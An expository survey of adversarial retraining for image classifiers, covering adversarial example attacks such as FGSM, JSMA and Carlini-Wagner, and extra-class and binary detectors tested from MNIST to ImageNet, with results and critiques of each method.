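# Adversarial retraining: training image classifiers to recognise adversarial examples, from MNIST to ImageNet

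## Adversarial examples and what it means to detect them

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely visible change to a picture can make such a network return a wrong label, even one the experimenter chose. They slightly altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled one after another "ostrich". They called such altered inputs adversarial examples.

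Many defences try to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly. Adversarial retraining has the smaller aim of detecting them. A network learns from manipulated images to recognise manipulation, and the system rejects any image the network flags. Researchers proposed two forms of it in early 2017. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, dismissed both within the year based on results from small images. In 2020, Ozbulak and colleagues reported that one of the two works on large images. It is still unclear how far Carlini and Wagner's conclusion holds for larger images and more data.

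Write $C(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to an image $x$. If $x$ is a genuine picture with $C(x) = l$, then a second image $x'$ is an adversarial example when

$$x' \text{ is close to } x \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') \neq l.$$

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label $t$ needs the stricter condition $C(x') = t$, which makes the attack a targeted one.

Closeness is a proxy for the condition that a person would still see the same thing in both pictures, which nobody can compute directly. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) include that condition in their definition of an adversarial example. They treat the human viewer as a second classifier, whose label must stay the same while the machine's label changes.

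Random noise has a much weaker effect than deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until a reader could hardly make them out, and about half were still labelled correctly. Deliberate changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation left none correct. An image is adversarial only in relation to a particular network, though many adversarial examples also fool others. When the same researchers made examples against one digit-reading network and fed them to another, the second mislabelled between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. This effect, called transfer, lets an attacker who has no access to a network make adversarial examples for it using a substitute.

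### Three image datasets

Most experiments on attacks and defences use one of three collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Colour | Values per image | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | greyscale | 784 | 10 | 70,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | small pictures of objects such as trucks and aeroplanes | 32 × 32 | colour | 3,072 | 10 | 60,000 |
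| ImageNet (1,000-class subset) | photographs | varies; often rescaled to 299 × 299 | colour | 268,203 at that size | 1,000 | about 1.28 million for training, 50,000 for validation |

ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and each network rescales them to its own input size. The 299 × 299 in the table is the size for Inception v3, which several of the attack papers use. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) write in *Adversarial Examples* that ImageNet has 14,197,122 images in 1,000 classes, but that image count is for the whole collection, which has many more classes. They also note that most work on attacks uses only part of ImageNet because it is so large.

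Nearly every pixel in an MNIST image is either ink or blank paper. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a person can therefore still read a digit after every pixel has changed by a quarter of the full range. So attackers make far larger changes to MNIST images than to photographs.

### Measuring the change

With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\delta = x' - x$ for the change, the two usual measures of distortion are

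$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between two images, so it accumulates change over the whole image. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and a third measure, L0, is the number of altered pixels. Changing one MNIST pixel from black to white gives an L2 norm and an L-infinity norm of 1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. For the same change across a 299 × 299 colour image, the L-infinity norm is still 0.1 but the L2 norm is about 52, so an L2 figure means little without the image size.

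Image size may also make the attacker's job easier. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a purely linear unit with weights $w$, whose output is $w^\top x + w^\top \delta$ when a change $\delta$ is added to the image $x$. An attacker who may move each input value by at most $\epsilon$ raises the output most by choosing $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The increase is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. The L-infinity norm of $\delta$ does not grow with $n$, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. With the same $\epsilon$, the increase would be about 342 times as large for a 299 × 299 colour image as for an MNIST digit if the average weight magnitude were the same, which it may not be. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that this reasoning extends to deep networks, and the success of their simple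 attack was part of their evidence.

### The attacks

Researchers use the same few attacks to generate training data for detectors and to test the detectors. All of these attacks depend on gradients. During training, software uses the gradient of the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) to adjust the network's weights. An attacker uses the gradient to adjust the image's pixels while holding the weights fixed.

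The L-BFGS attack is the original one. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier return a chosen label $l$ while every pixel stays in range. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x + r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

with L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser. The constant $c$ balances a small change against a successful one, and a search over $c$ finds an adversarial image close to the original. The price is computing time.

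Goodfellow and colleagues wanted speed. Their fast gradient sign method computes a single gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss $J$ for the true label $y$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one of their networks got 89.4% of the altered test images wrong. Their ImageNet demonstration needed only $\epsilon = 0.007$, which in that network's number format is the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

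The iterative form repeats this move in small steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, start from the genuine image and compute

$$x'_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_N, y))\big\},$$

where the clipping pulls any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255 they used $\alpha = 1$, which for $\epsilon = 16$ means twenty steps. They ran both methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The single step halved the accuracy of Inception v3 even at the smallest $\epsilon$, and the iterative attacks fooled it more often with finer changes. They also added a version that aims for the label the network considers least likely, because an undirected attack on 1,000 classes may achieve no more than swapping one breed of sled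 dog for another.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, changes few pixels but may change each of them completely. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes how the attack computes the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each pixel affects the output for each class. The attack picks the pair of pixels that best raises the target class's output while lowering the sum of the others, changes both, recomputes the table and repeats. It uses pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. For example, one pixel might raise the target by 5 but also raise the others by 0.1, while another might lower the target by 0.5 and the others by 6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9. On MNIST, the attack reached its target 97% of the time and changed an average of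 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. At ImageNet size, each step would require a search through about $2^{36}$ pairs, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the attack failed there.

Their own attack returns to optimisation and has become the standard test for detectors. It uses the logits $Z(x)$, the raw scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. For a target label $t$, the L2 version minimises

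$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it turns negative once the target leads. The constant $\kappa$ sets the lead the attack aims for. Suppose the target's logit is 12 and the runner-up's is 9. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term is already at its minimum, so the attack only tries to shrink the distance. With $\kappa = 10$, it keeps trying to increase the lead until it reaches 10. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes $\kappa$ as the minimum margin of confidence and notes that at $\kappa = 0$ a slight further change may undo the effect.

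Adversarial examples that one network misclassifies with high confidence are more likely to transfer, or fool another network too. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and raised the confidence parameter $\kappa$ from 0 to 40. The share of examples that also fooled the second network rose steadily to nearly 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. A detector's score against examples made with one value of $\kappa$ therefore may not hold for another.

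Carlini and Wagner's 2016 measurements also give a first idea of what a detector has to find. With randomly chosen targets, their L2 attack never failed, and the mean distance was 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. Spread evenly over all the values in an image, those distances come to changes of about 0.063, 0.006 and 0.002 per value. The ImageNet change is about half a step on the 8-bit scale, so larger images don't necessarily force the attacker to make larger changes to each pixel. However, Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing models directly, and small changes across 268,203 values may still be easier to detect than larger changes across 784.

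### Three ways to train on adversarial examples

An obvious use of adversarial examples is to train a classifier on them, which requires choosing how to label them. Adversarial training keeps the correct label, so an altered picture of a 7 is still labelled 7. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into their training data, and Goodfellow and colleagues later gave the idea a simple form, in which half of the loss comes from the genuine image and half from its fast-gradient-sign version, both with the true label $y$. If the training succeeds, the classifier still recognises the altered picture as a 7.

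The other two options do not try to classify the adversarial image correctly. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the extra-class method takes a classifier with $N$ classes, generates an adversarial example $x'_i$ from each training image $x_i$, gives all of these the new label $N+1$, and trains a classifier on the enlarged set. The binary detector leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a separate network to label images as genuine or adversarial. That network's output is used to decide whether to trust the classifier's answer.

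In what follows, "adversarial retraining" refers only to the extra class and the binary detector. Researchers have used the term inconsistently. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner used "adversarial re-training" for Goodfellow's method of training on adversarial examples with correct labels; a year later they put the extra class and the binary detector under the heading "Adversarial Retraining". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) avoids the confusion by sorting defences by aim, with training for correct classification in one family and detection in another.

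To succeed, adversarial training has to recover the true label of every altered image, while a detector only has to identify which images have been altered. Detection seems easier, but unlike adversarial training, it assumes that altered images have something in common that genuine images lack and that an attacker cannot remove.

### What the attacker knows

Whether an attacker can evade a detector depends on what the attacker knows, and Carlini and Wagner test detectors against three kinds of attacker. The uninformed attacker (they say "zero-knowledge") has full access to the classifier but doesn't know that a detector exists. The partly informed attacker ("limited-knowledge") knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither its trained parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains another detector on similar data, attacks that, and relies on the attack transferring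 to the real one. The informed attacker ("perfect-knowledge") also knows the detector's trained parameters, and looks for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

The first test of a detector is against an uninformed attacker, who does not try to evade it. A detector that misses these attacks has failed, and harder tests are unnecessary. If it catches them, the next test is against an informed attacker. If the informed attacker fails, a partly informed one will fail too, because he has the same aim and less information. The partly informed attacker therefore needs testing only when a detector stops the uninformed attacker but not the informed one.

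### Detection rate and false alarm rate

A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that it flags. Both are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every input has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%. Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the user. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

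The detection rate also depends on which images count as adversarial. Kurakin and colleagues count every image that their methods produce, whether or not the classifier gets it wrong. Flagging an image therefore raises a detector's measured rate even if the classifier would have labelled that image correctly.

When adversarial images are rare, even a detector with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate can be wrong in most of its flags. Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 1% is run on a million images, of which one in a thousand is adversarial. It would flag 970 of the 1,000 adversarial images and 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine ones, so only about 9% of its 10,960 flags would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of genuine and adversarial images, 99% of its flags would be correct. In the million-image case, cutting the false alarm rate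 to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to 49%, whereas raising only the detection rate to 100% would leave it at about 9%.

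## An extra class for adversarial inputs, 2014 to early 2017

### A class for fooling images

The researchers who proposed the extra class in 2017 credited Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), who had added a class for "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. These images look like static or abstract patterns to a person, but a network assigns them to a familiar class with near certainty.

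Nguyen and colleagues made their fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the ones that raise the network's confidence in some class. In one version, each pixel changed independently, which produced static. In the other, a small network called a CPPN computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns. Neither version started from a real picture, and the results could lie far from every image in the dataset.

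A network trained on MNIST gave both types a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the network had overfitted because MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so they repeated the experiment with AlexNet and the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. Static was much less effective at fooling AlexNet, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations. Patterns still reached 88.11% after 5,000, so a large dataset alone did not stop the network from being fooled.

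They then tried retraining, using only the patterned images. They put images that had fooled the first network into a new class $n+1$, trained a second network on the enlarged set, and ran evolution again against it. On MNIST they began with 6,000 fooling images and added 1,000 in each later round. Retraining barely helped, as twelve of the fourteen retrained networks still gave new fooling images a median confidence above 97%. The last network's median was 99.15%, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of its training set.

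On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the error rate on genuine photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining helped far more on ImageNet than on MNIST, but only when fooling images were heavily over-represented. The new class held 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class. Over-representation made no difference on MNIST.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. To check what the retrained network had learned, they showed it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with CPPNs on a website. The network put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had never seen any like them. It had apparently learned to recognise images made by CPPNs. If so, there is little reason to expect the same success with adversarial examples, because a slightly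 altered photograph still looks like a photograph.

### The argument from distributions

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, turned the extra class against adversarial examples and gave a theoretical reason why it should work. Take one class, such as pictures of a 7, and consider three distributions:

- $D_{\text{real}}$, the true distribution of 7s;
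- $D_{\text{train}}$, the approximation that a classifier learns from a limited number of training images;
- $D_{\text{adv}}$, the distribution of altered 7s that the classifier gets wrong.

An altered 7 is still a 7, so $D_{\text{adv}}$ is consistent with $D_{\text{real}}$. But $D_{\text{adv}}$ cannot equal $D_{\text{train}}$. If it did, the classifier would label the altered 7s correctly. Grosse and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training images, whichever attack produced them. They also conclude that a statistical test can detect the difference with enough examples.

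This argument has a gap. It separates adversarial examples from what the classifier has *learned*, but a detector has to separate them from genuine images. Genuine images come from $D_{\text{real}}$, and under this argument adversarial examples are also consistent with $D_{\text{real}}$.

The argument can be repaired. If a classifier gets 1% of genuine images wrong and, by construction, 100% of adversarial ones, the two sets of images must differ in some way. But the only difference this guarantees is that the classifier's label is wrong for one set and usually right for the other. A detector could use that difference only if it knew the correct labels, in which case it would be a better classifier than the one it protects. The argument doesn't guarantee a second difference that a detector could learn more easily, such as a distinctive pattern in the pixels. Whether one exists has to be tested,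 and the answer may vary by attack.

### Testing batches of inputs

Grosse and colleagues looked for such a difference with a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Theirs uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let $g$ be a function that turns an image into a number, and write $\bar g_A$ and $\bar g_B$ for its averages over two sets of images $A$ and $B$. Then

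$$\mathrm{MMD}(A, B) = \sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \big( \bar g_A - \bar g_B \big).$$

The formula uses the function in a family $\mathcal{G}$ whose average differs most between the two sets. The family depends on a kernel, which measures how similar two images are. Grosse and colleagues used a standard Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels. They resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large the MMD gets by chance, and rejected the hypothesis that the two sets came from the same distribution when the p-value fell below 0.05. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size only if the test rejected that hypothesis in all 200 repetitions.

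A batch of 50 adversarial inputs was usually enough for the test to detect them. On MNIST, it needed 50 fast-gradient-sign images, 100 JSMA images, or only 10 images from an attack that makes large changes to fool a linear classifier. It failed to detect even 500 images from an attack on decision trees that alters about one pixel per image. Testing each class separately reduced the number of JSMA images needed to 50. The test accepted batches of genuine images about 95% of the time, as expected with a threshold of 0.05.

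The MMD values also show that the test responds to unusual images in general. Two sets of genuine MNIST images had an MMD of 0.105. JSMA raised it to 0.14 and the fast gradient sign method, at $\epsilon = 0.275$, to 0.603. Blurring raised it to 1.021, more than any of the attacks did, so a defender who relied on this test would also get false alarms from out-of-focus images.

Grosse and colleagues wrote that in theory an attacker cannot mislead a statistical test, because adversarial examples necessarily deviate from the expected distribution. They added that detecting this deviation may require an unlimited number of inputs, and they found that an attacker can weaken the test by hiding a few adversarial images among many genuine ones. Within months, Carlini and Wagner reported that the test also missed images made with their attack, even in a batch of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

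Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced that failure on CIFAR-10 with six attacks. They traced it to how earlier researchers had used the test, not to the two distributions being the same. Those researchers had used a Gaussian kernel, which is a poor measure of similarity between images, and had not tuned its width to make the test more sensitive. Their resampling also assumed independent inputs, but an attacker may make several adversarial images from one photograph. When inputs are dependent, the test can too often find a difference between sets that come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues instead compared images by features from the inner layers of a trained classifier, tuned the kernel, and used a resampling method that allows for dependence. Their version separated adversarial images from genuine ones.

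This supports the claim of Grosse and colleagues for existing attacks, though not for every possible attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, showed that an attacker can target the test by repeatedly adjusting the data to lower the test statistic. They also proposed training the kernel on such data as a defence. According to *USAD* (2026), MMD-based detectors still lose power as the batch of inputs shrinks.

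### Training the extra class

A batch test can warn a defender of an attack, but it doesn't identify the altered images. A single image gives almost no information about the distribution it came from, and Grosse and colleagues found that the simple outlier detectors they tried could not handle data with so many dimensions. They reasoned that if a test can detect a difference between batches of genuine and adversarial inputs, a network might learn that difference well enough to judge single inputs. They trained an ordinary classifier, attacked it on its own training data, and put all the resulting adversarial examples into one "outlier" class. They then trained a new network on the original data and the adversarial examples, with each batch two-thirds genuine and one-third adversarial.

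They evaluated the new network by attacking it with its own parameters and images from the test set. For JSMA, which needs a target class, they always chose the most likely wrong class other than the outlier class. The network could detect an attacked image by choosing the outlier class, recover it by giving the original label, or make an error by choosing any other class. Recovery counts as a success for the defender because the attack has not changed the answer.

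### What the extra class detected

On MNIST, the results depended heavily on whether the training and test data used the same attack. The JSMA limits are the maximum number of pixels the attack may change.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Detected | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.275 | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.2 | 99.78% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
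| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.275 | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.4 | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| JSMA, up to 200 pixels | JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |
| JSMA, up to 200 pixels | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.1 | 77.16% | 2.04% | 20.8% |
| JSMA, up to 200 pixels | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.4 | 98.45% | 0.22% | 1.33% |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.275 | JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 9.63% | 0% | 90.37% |

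The cost for genuine images was small. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the false alarm rate was about 0.5%.

The detection rates above 99% come from a weak test. The fast gradient sign method is designed only to raise the loss for the true label, and pushing an image into the outlier class does that as well as any other mistake, even though the defender then catches the image. This probably doesn't fully explain the high rates, because the network also detected every fast-gradient-sign image at $\epsilon = 0.275$ when Grosse and colleagues made the images on a separate network without an outlier class. JSMA, which targeted a genuine class, got past the detector about one time in six.

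The last row of the table is the most damaging. A network trained on JSMA images did well against larger fast-gradient-sign changes, but one trained on fast-gradient-sign images made errors on 90.37% of JSMA images and was only slightly more robust than an unprotected network. If all adversarial examples shared an easily learned feature, training on either attack should have helped against the other. Grosse and colleagues suggest that fast-gradient-sign images lie off to one side of the genuine data, while JSMA images lie between the genuine classes. The JSMA-trained network also flagged many of the genuine digits that a normal network would have confused with another digit, which fits that explanation.

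They also tested the method on two datasets that contain no images. One was DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android applications, 5,560 of them malicious, each described by 955 yes-or-no features. The extra class lowered accuracy there by only 0.2 percentage points, but it did little against direct attacks. The network still misclassified about 92% of fast-gradient-sign inputs. This failure is striking because the attack produces values other than 0 and 1, which a simple check of the input format would have caught. JSMA also kept succeeding, although it now had to change an average of 5.8 features instead of 2.3. That increase is the source of the paper's headline claim that the defence raises the attacker's cost by 150%, but it amounts to three or four more features out of 955.

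The MicroRNA data consists of 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of them from patients with breast cancer, with five measurements per sample. On this data, the result depended on the model. Against the largest fast-gradient-sign change, logistic regression (a simple linear model) had an error rate of 87.2% with the extra class and 95.7% without it. A small neural network with the extra class had an error rate of 0.7%. Grosse and colleagues attributed the difference to the limited capacity of logistic regression. Accuracy on genuine samples dropped by about two percentage points for both models.

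Another experiment tested transfer from a substitute network trained on the same data as the defended network, which made the test demanding. On MNIST, JSMA images caused 2.7% errors when the substitute had no extra class and about 6.7% when it had one. On DREBIN, adding the extra class to the substitute raised the error rate from 0.8% to 35.8%. Knowing what kind of defence to expect therefore helped the attacker a great deal on DREBIN, even without the defence's parameters.

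Grosse and colleagues used only simple attacks, none of which searched for the smallest change that would fool the defended network. Carlini and Wagner soon applied such a search and defeated the extra class. In a footnote to a later version of their paper, Grosse and colleagues accept that optimisation-based attacks defeat the approach, but note that these attacks take more computation. That concession also weakens the argument from distributions. Every successful attack satisfies the argument's premises, so if the argument guaranteed detection in practice, the extra class should have caught the more careful attack too.

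### The NULL label

In March 2017, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues proposed another extra class, the NULL label, in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*. They addressed a narrower threat, an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier and relies on adversarial examples transferring from a substitute model. They also thought it a mistake to reject every altered input outright. Genuine test images always differ slightly from the training images, so a classifier that learns to reject any small deviation will reject many of them too. Their classifier therefore learns to give NULL a higher probability the more an image has been changed.

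The network first trains for one pass over the genuine images, so that it is accurate enough to be worth attacking. The next step measures how much change it takes to fool the network. An attack alters validation images one pixel at a time until the network gets each one wrong. If 30% of these attacks succeed with less than a given amount of change, the network is trained to give an image with that amount of change a NULL probability of 0.3. In the main phase, the network trains on a mixture of genuine and adversarial images for 200 passes. The adversarial images come from attacks on the current network, whereas Grosse and colleagues prepared theirs in advance on a different network.

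For an image with NULL probability $p$ and $K$ genuine classes, the network learns to output

$$q(1-p) \text{ for the true class} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{K-1} \text{ for each other class.}$$

The constant $q$ keeps the network from becoming overconfident even on unaltered images. On MNIST, where $K = 10$, Hosseini and colleagues used $q = 0.9$. A digit with $p = 0.5$ then has targets of 0.5 for NULL, 0.45 for the correct digit and about 0.006 for each of the others.

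They tested the method on MNIST and on German traffic signs in 43 classes, converted to 28 × 28 greyscale images. Accuracy on genuine images was 99.46% for digits and 97.37% for signs, both within half a percentage point of an ordinary network's. Without the defence, targeted attacks from a substitute trained on only 100 labelled digits transferred up to 78% of the time. With the NULL label, no attack on MNIST transferred. On traffic signs, the rate was near zero for attacks that changed a few pixels and below 10% for attacks that changed all of them slightly. The remaining successes came from moderate changes, since the network usually gave the correct label after small changes and NULL after large ones.

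An attacker gained little from querying the classifier, because it labelled most of the altered images NULL, which revealed almost nothing about the boundaries between the real classes. These are good results against weak attackers. Hosseini and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters, and the substitutes had very little training data. Their images were also as small as MNIST's, so the experiment does not show how well the defence works on larger ones.

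Genuine images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, but an ordinary classifier assigns one of its known classes to every point in that space. Hosseini and colleagues hoped to use the extra class more broadly, by training the classifier to label the rest of the space NULL. Grosse and colleagues had considered a similar idea, training on samples from everywhere outside the regions that the genuine classes occupy, but judged it infeasible in practice.

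*Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) points out that many adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between two genuine classes. An extra class trained only on them therefore covers a strip along that boundary and leaves the rest of the space outside the genuine classes uncovered. The paper proposes training the extra class on unrelated images spread evenly around the genuine classes.

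## A separate detector with two outputs, 2017

Adding an extra class means retraining the classifier, which a defender may be unable or unwilling to do. Retraining also changes the labels the classifier gives genuine images, and in Grosse and colleagues' experiments it lowered accuracy slightly. A binary detector leaves the classifier unchanged, so every image the detector accepts gets the same label as before.

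The defender still has to attack the classifier to produce training examples, train a second network on them and run both networks on every input. False alarms also reduce the system's accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of genuine images correctly and the detector wrongly flags 2% of genuine images. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the whole system labels about 93% correctly. The defender can trade false alarms against missed adversarial examples by moving the detector's threshold, without changing the classifier.

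Two groups published such detectors in early 2017. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, fed their detector the values that the classifier computes in its inner layers. Two months later, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, fed theirs the image itself. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes a ready-made detector of each kind.

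### A detector that works on pixels

The procedure of Gong and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier $f_1$ on genuine images, then attack it to make an adversarial version of every training and test image.
2. Shuffle the genuine and adversarial training images together, label them 0 and 1, and train a binary classifier $f_2$ on them.
3. Test $f_2$ separately on the genuine and the adversarial test images.
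4. Attack $f_2$ itself, starting from both kinds of test image, and test it again on the results.

For their main results, they used the fast gradient sign method and a variant that moves the image towards a chosen label. They tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Genuine images labelled correctly by the classifier | Adversarial images labelled correctly by the classifier | Genuine images accepted by the detector | Adversarial images flagged by the detector |
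|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.14% | 2.13% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.79% | 15.00% | 99% | 100% |
| SVHN | 93.78% | 24.53% | 100% | 100% |

These scores are nearly perfect on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although Carlini and Wagner later wrote that the defence made no claim about CIFAR. The detection rates include some altered images that did not fool the classifier, which still labelled almost a quarter of the altered SVHN images correctly.

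The table shows only the successful training runs. Gong and colleagues write that the detector's accuracy on genuine images was always near 1, while its accuracy on adversarial images was near either 1 or 0, never in between. A network that calls every image genuine would score near 1 on genuine images and near 0 on adversarial ones. It would also classify half of a balanced training set correctly, so in the failed runs training seems never to have got beyond that constant answer. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Ozbulak and colleagues connect an earlier report of accuracies of either 0% or 100% with a shortage of training data, because their own detectors gave inconsistent results when trained on less. Whatever the cause, a detector may miss an attack because its training failed, not because the attack is undetectable.

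### The second-round attack

The fourth step tests whether an attacker could alter an adversarial image again so that it evades the detector $f_2$ and still fools $f_1$. The detector is itself a neural network, so it should have adversarial examples of its own. Gong and colleagues wrote that the whole approach would be seriously flawed if the detector failed this test.

The detector seemed to pass. After the second attack, $f_2$ still flagged 100% of the adversarial images on all three datasets, so there was no need to check whether any still fooled the classifier. But the same attack on genuine images made the detector flag all of them on MNIST and SVHN and 99% on CIFAR-10. Gong and colleagues didn't consider this a problem, because their aim was to block adversarial images. It would matter to a defender whose system has to keep working, since an attacker could use the same method to make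 it reject legitimate inputs.

The result on genuine images is also a reason to doubt the result on adversarial ones. A network is not robust in general if a small change can push it from "genuine" to "adversarial" almost every time. More likely, the attack could push in only one direction. Gong and colleagues had trained $f_2$ to flag images with gradient-sign noise, and their second attack added more of it. That would make a genuine image look adversarial, but it would also leave an adversarial image looking adversarial when the attack was supposed to make it look genuine.

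The attack also had the wrong objective. To get past both networks, an attacker needs an image $x'$ close to $x$ for which

$$f_1(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad f_2(x') = 0,$$

where $y$ is the true label and 0 means "genuine". The second-round attack started from an image that met the first condition and then followed only the gradient of $f_2$. Nothing in it preserved the first condition, and nothing searched for the smallest change that would meet both. Its failure therefore says little about whether such images exist. Carlini and Wagner soon combined the two networks into a single objective and found them every time.

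### Fainter changes and unfamiliar attacks

Gong and colleagues had already found a simpler way to evade their detector, which was to use smaller perturbations without attacking the detector itself. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with fast-gradient-sign images at $\epsilon = 0.03$ and tested it on images with different values of $\epsilon$. It flagged 100% of the images at 0.3 and 0.1 and 99.97% at 0.03, but only 0.30% at 0.01. They report similar results on MNIST and SVHN.

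On the 8-bit scale, lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.03 to 0.01 reduces the change to each pixel value from about eight steps to between two and three. An attacker who didn't know about the detector could evade it by choosing a smaller $\epsilon$, as long as the fainter perturbations still fooled the classifier. Gong and colleagues don't give the classifier's accuracy at 0.01, so some of the images the detector missed may not have fooled the classifier.

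They suggested that the adversarial images made with a small $\epsilon$ include, in effect, those made with a larger one. That would explain why the detector worked on larger changes than it had trained on but not on smaller ones. If so, the problem might be fixed by training the detector on the smallest changes that still fool the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues had encountered the same problem in adversarial training and addressed it by mixing several values of $\epsilon$.

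Changing the type of attack hurt the detector as much as changing its strength. A detector trained on fast-gradient-sign images was over 99% accurate on them but did badly on JSMA images. Training on JSMA images produced the reverse. (Grosse and colleagues, using the extra class, had found this failure in only one direction, since training on JSMA did help against the fast gradient sign method.) When Gong and colleagues trained a detector on both kinds of image, it was over 99% accurate on both. They compared this to CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where a model trained on one dataset does poorly on the other but a model trained on both can do well on both.

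This comparison makes the remedy look better than it is, because it involves only two datasets, whereas an attacker can invent new kinds of change. Gong and colleagues illustrated the problem using adversarial training. They moved single images by various amounts in the fast-gradient-sign direction and in a random direction at right angles to it. Adversarial training had corrected the classifier's mistakes mostly along the first direction, and many combinations of the two still fooled it. These results fit better with a separate adversarial dataset for each family of attacks than with the two datasets, adversarial and clean, described in the paper's title.

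### A detector inside the classifier

Metzen and colleagues trained a classifier in the usual way, attacked it to get one adversarial example for each training image, and then froze its weights. Their detector is a small network that branches off at one of the classifier's layers and outputs $p_{\text{adv}}$, its estimate of the probability that the input is adversarial. This design reuses features the classifier has already computed from the image, but it ties the detector to that classifier. Gong and colleagues list as an advantage that their own detector makes no assumptions about the model it protects, though they too produced its training images by attacking that model.

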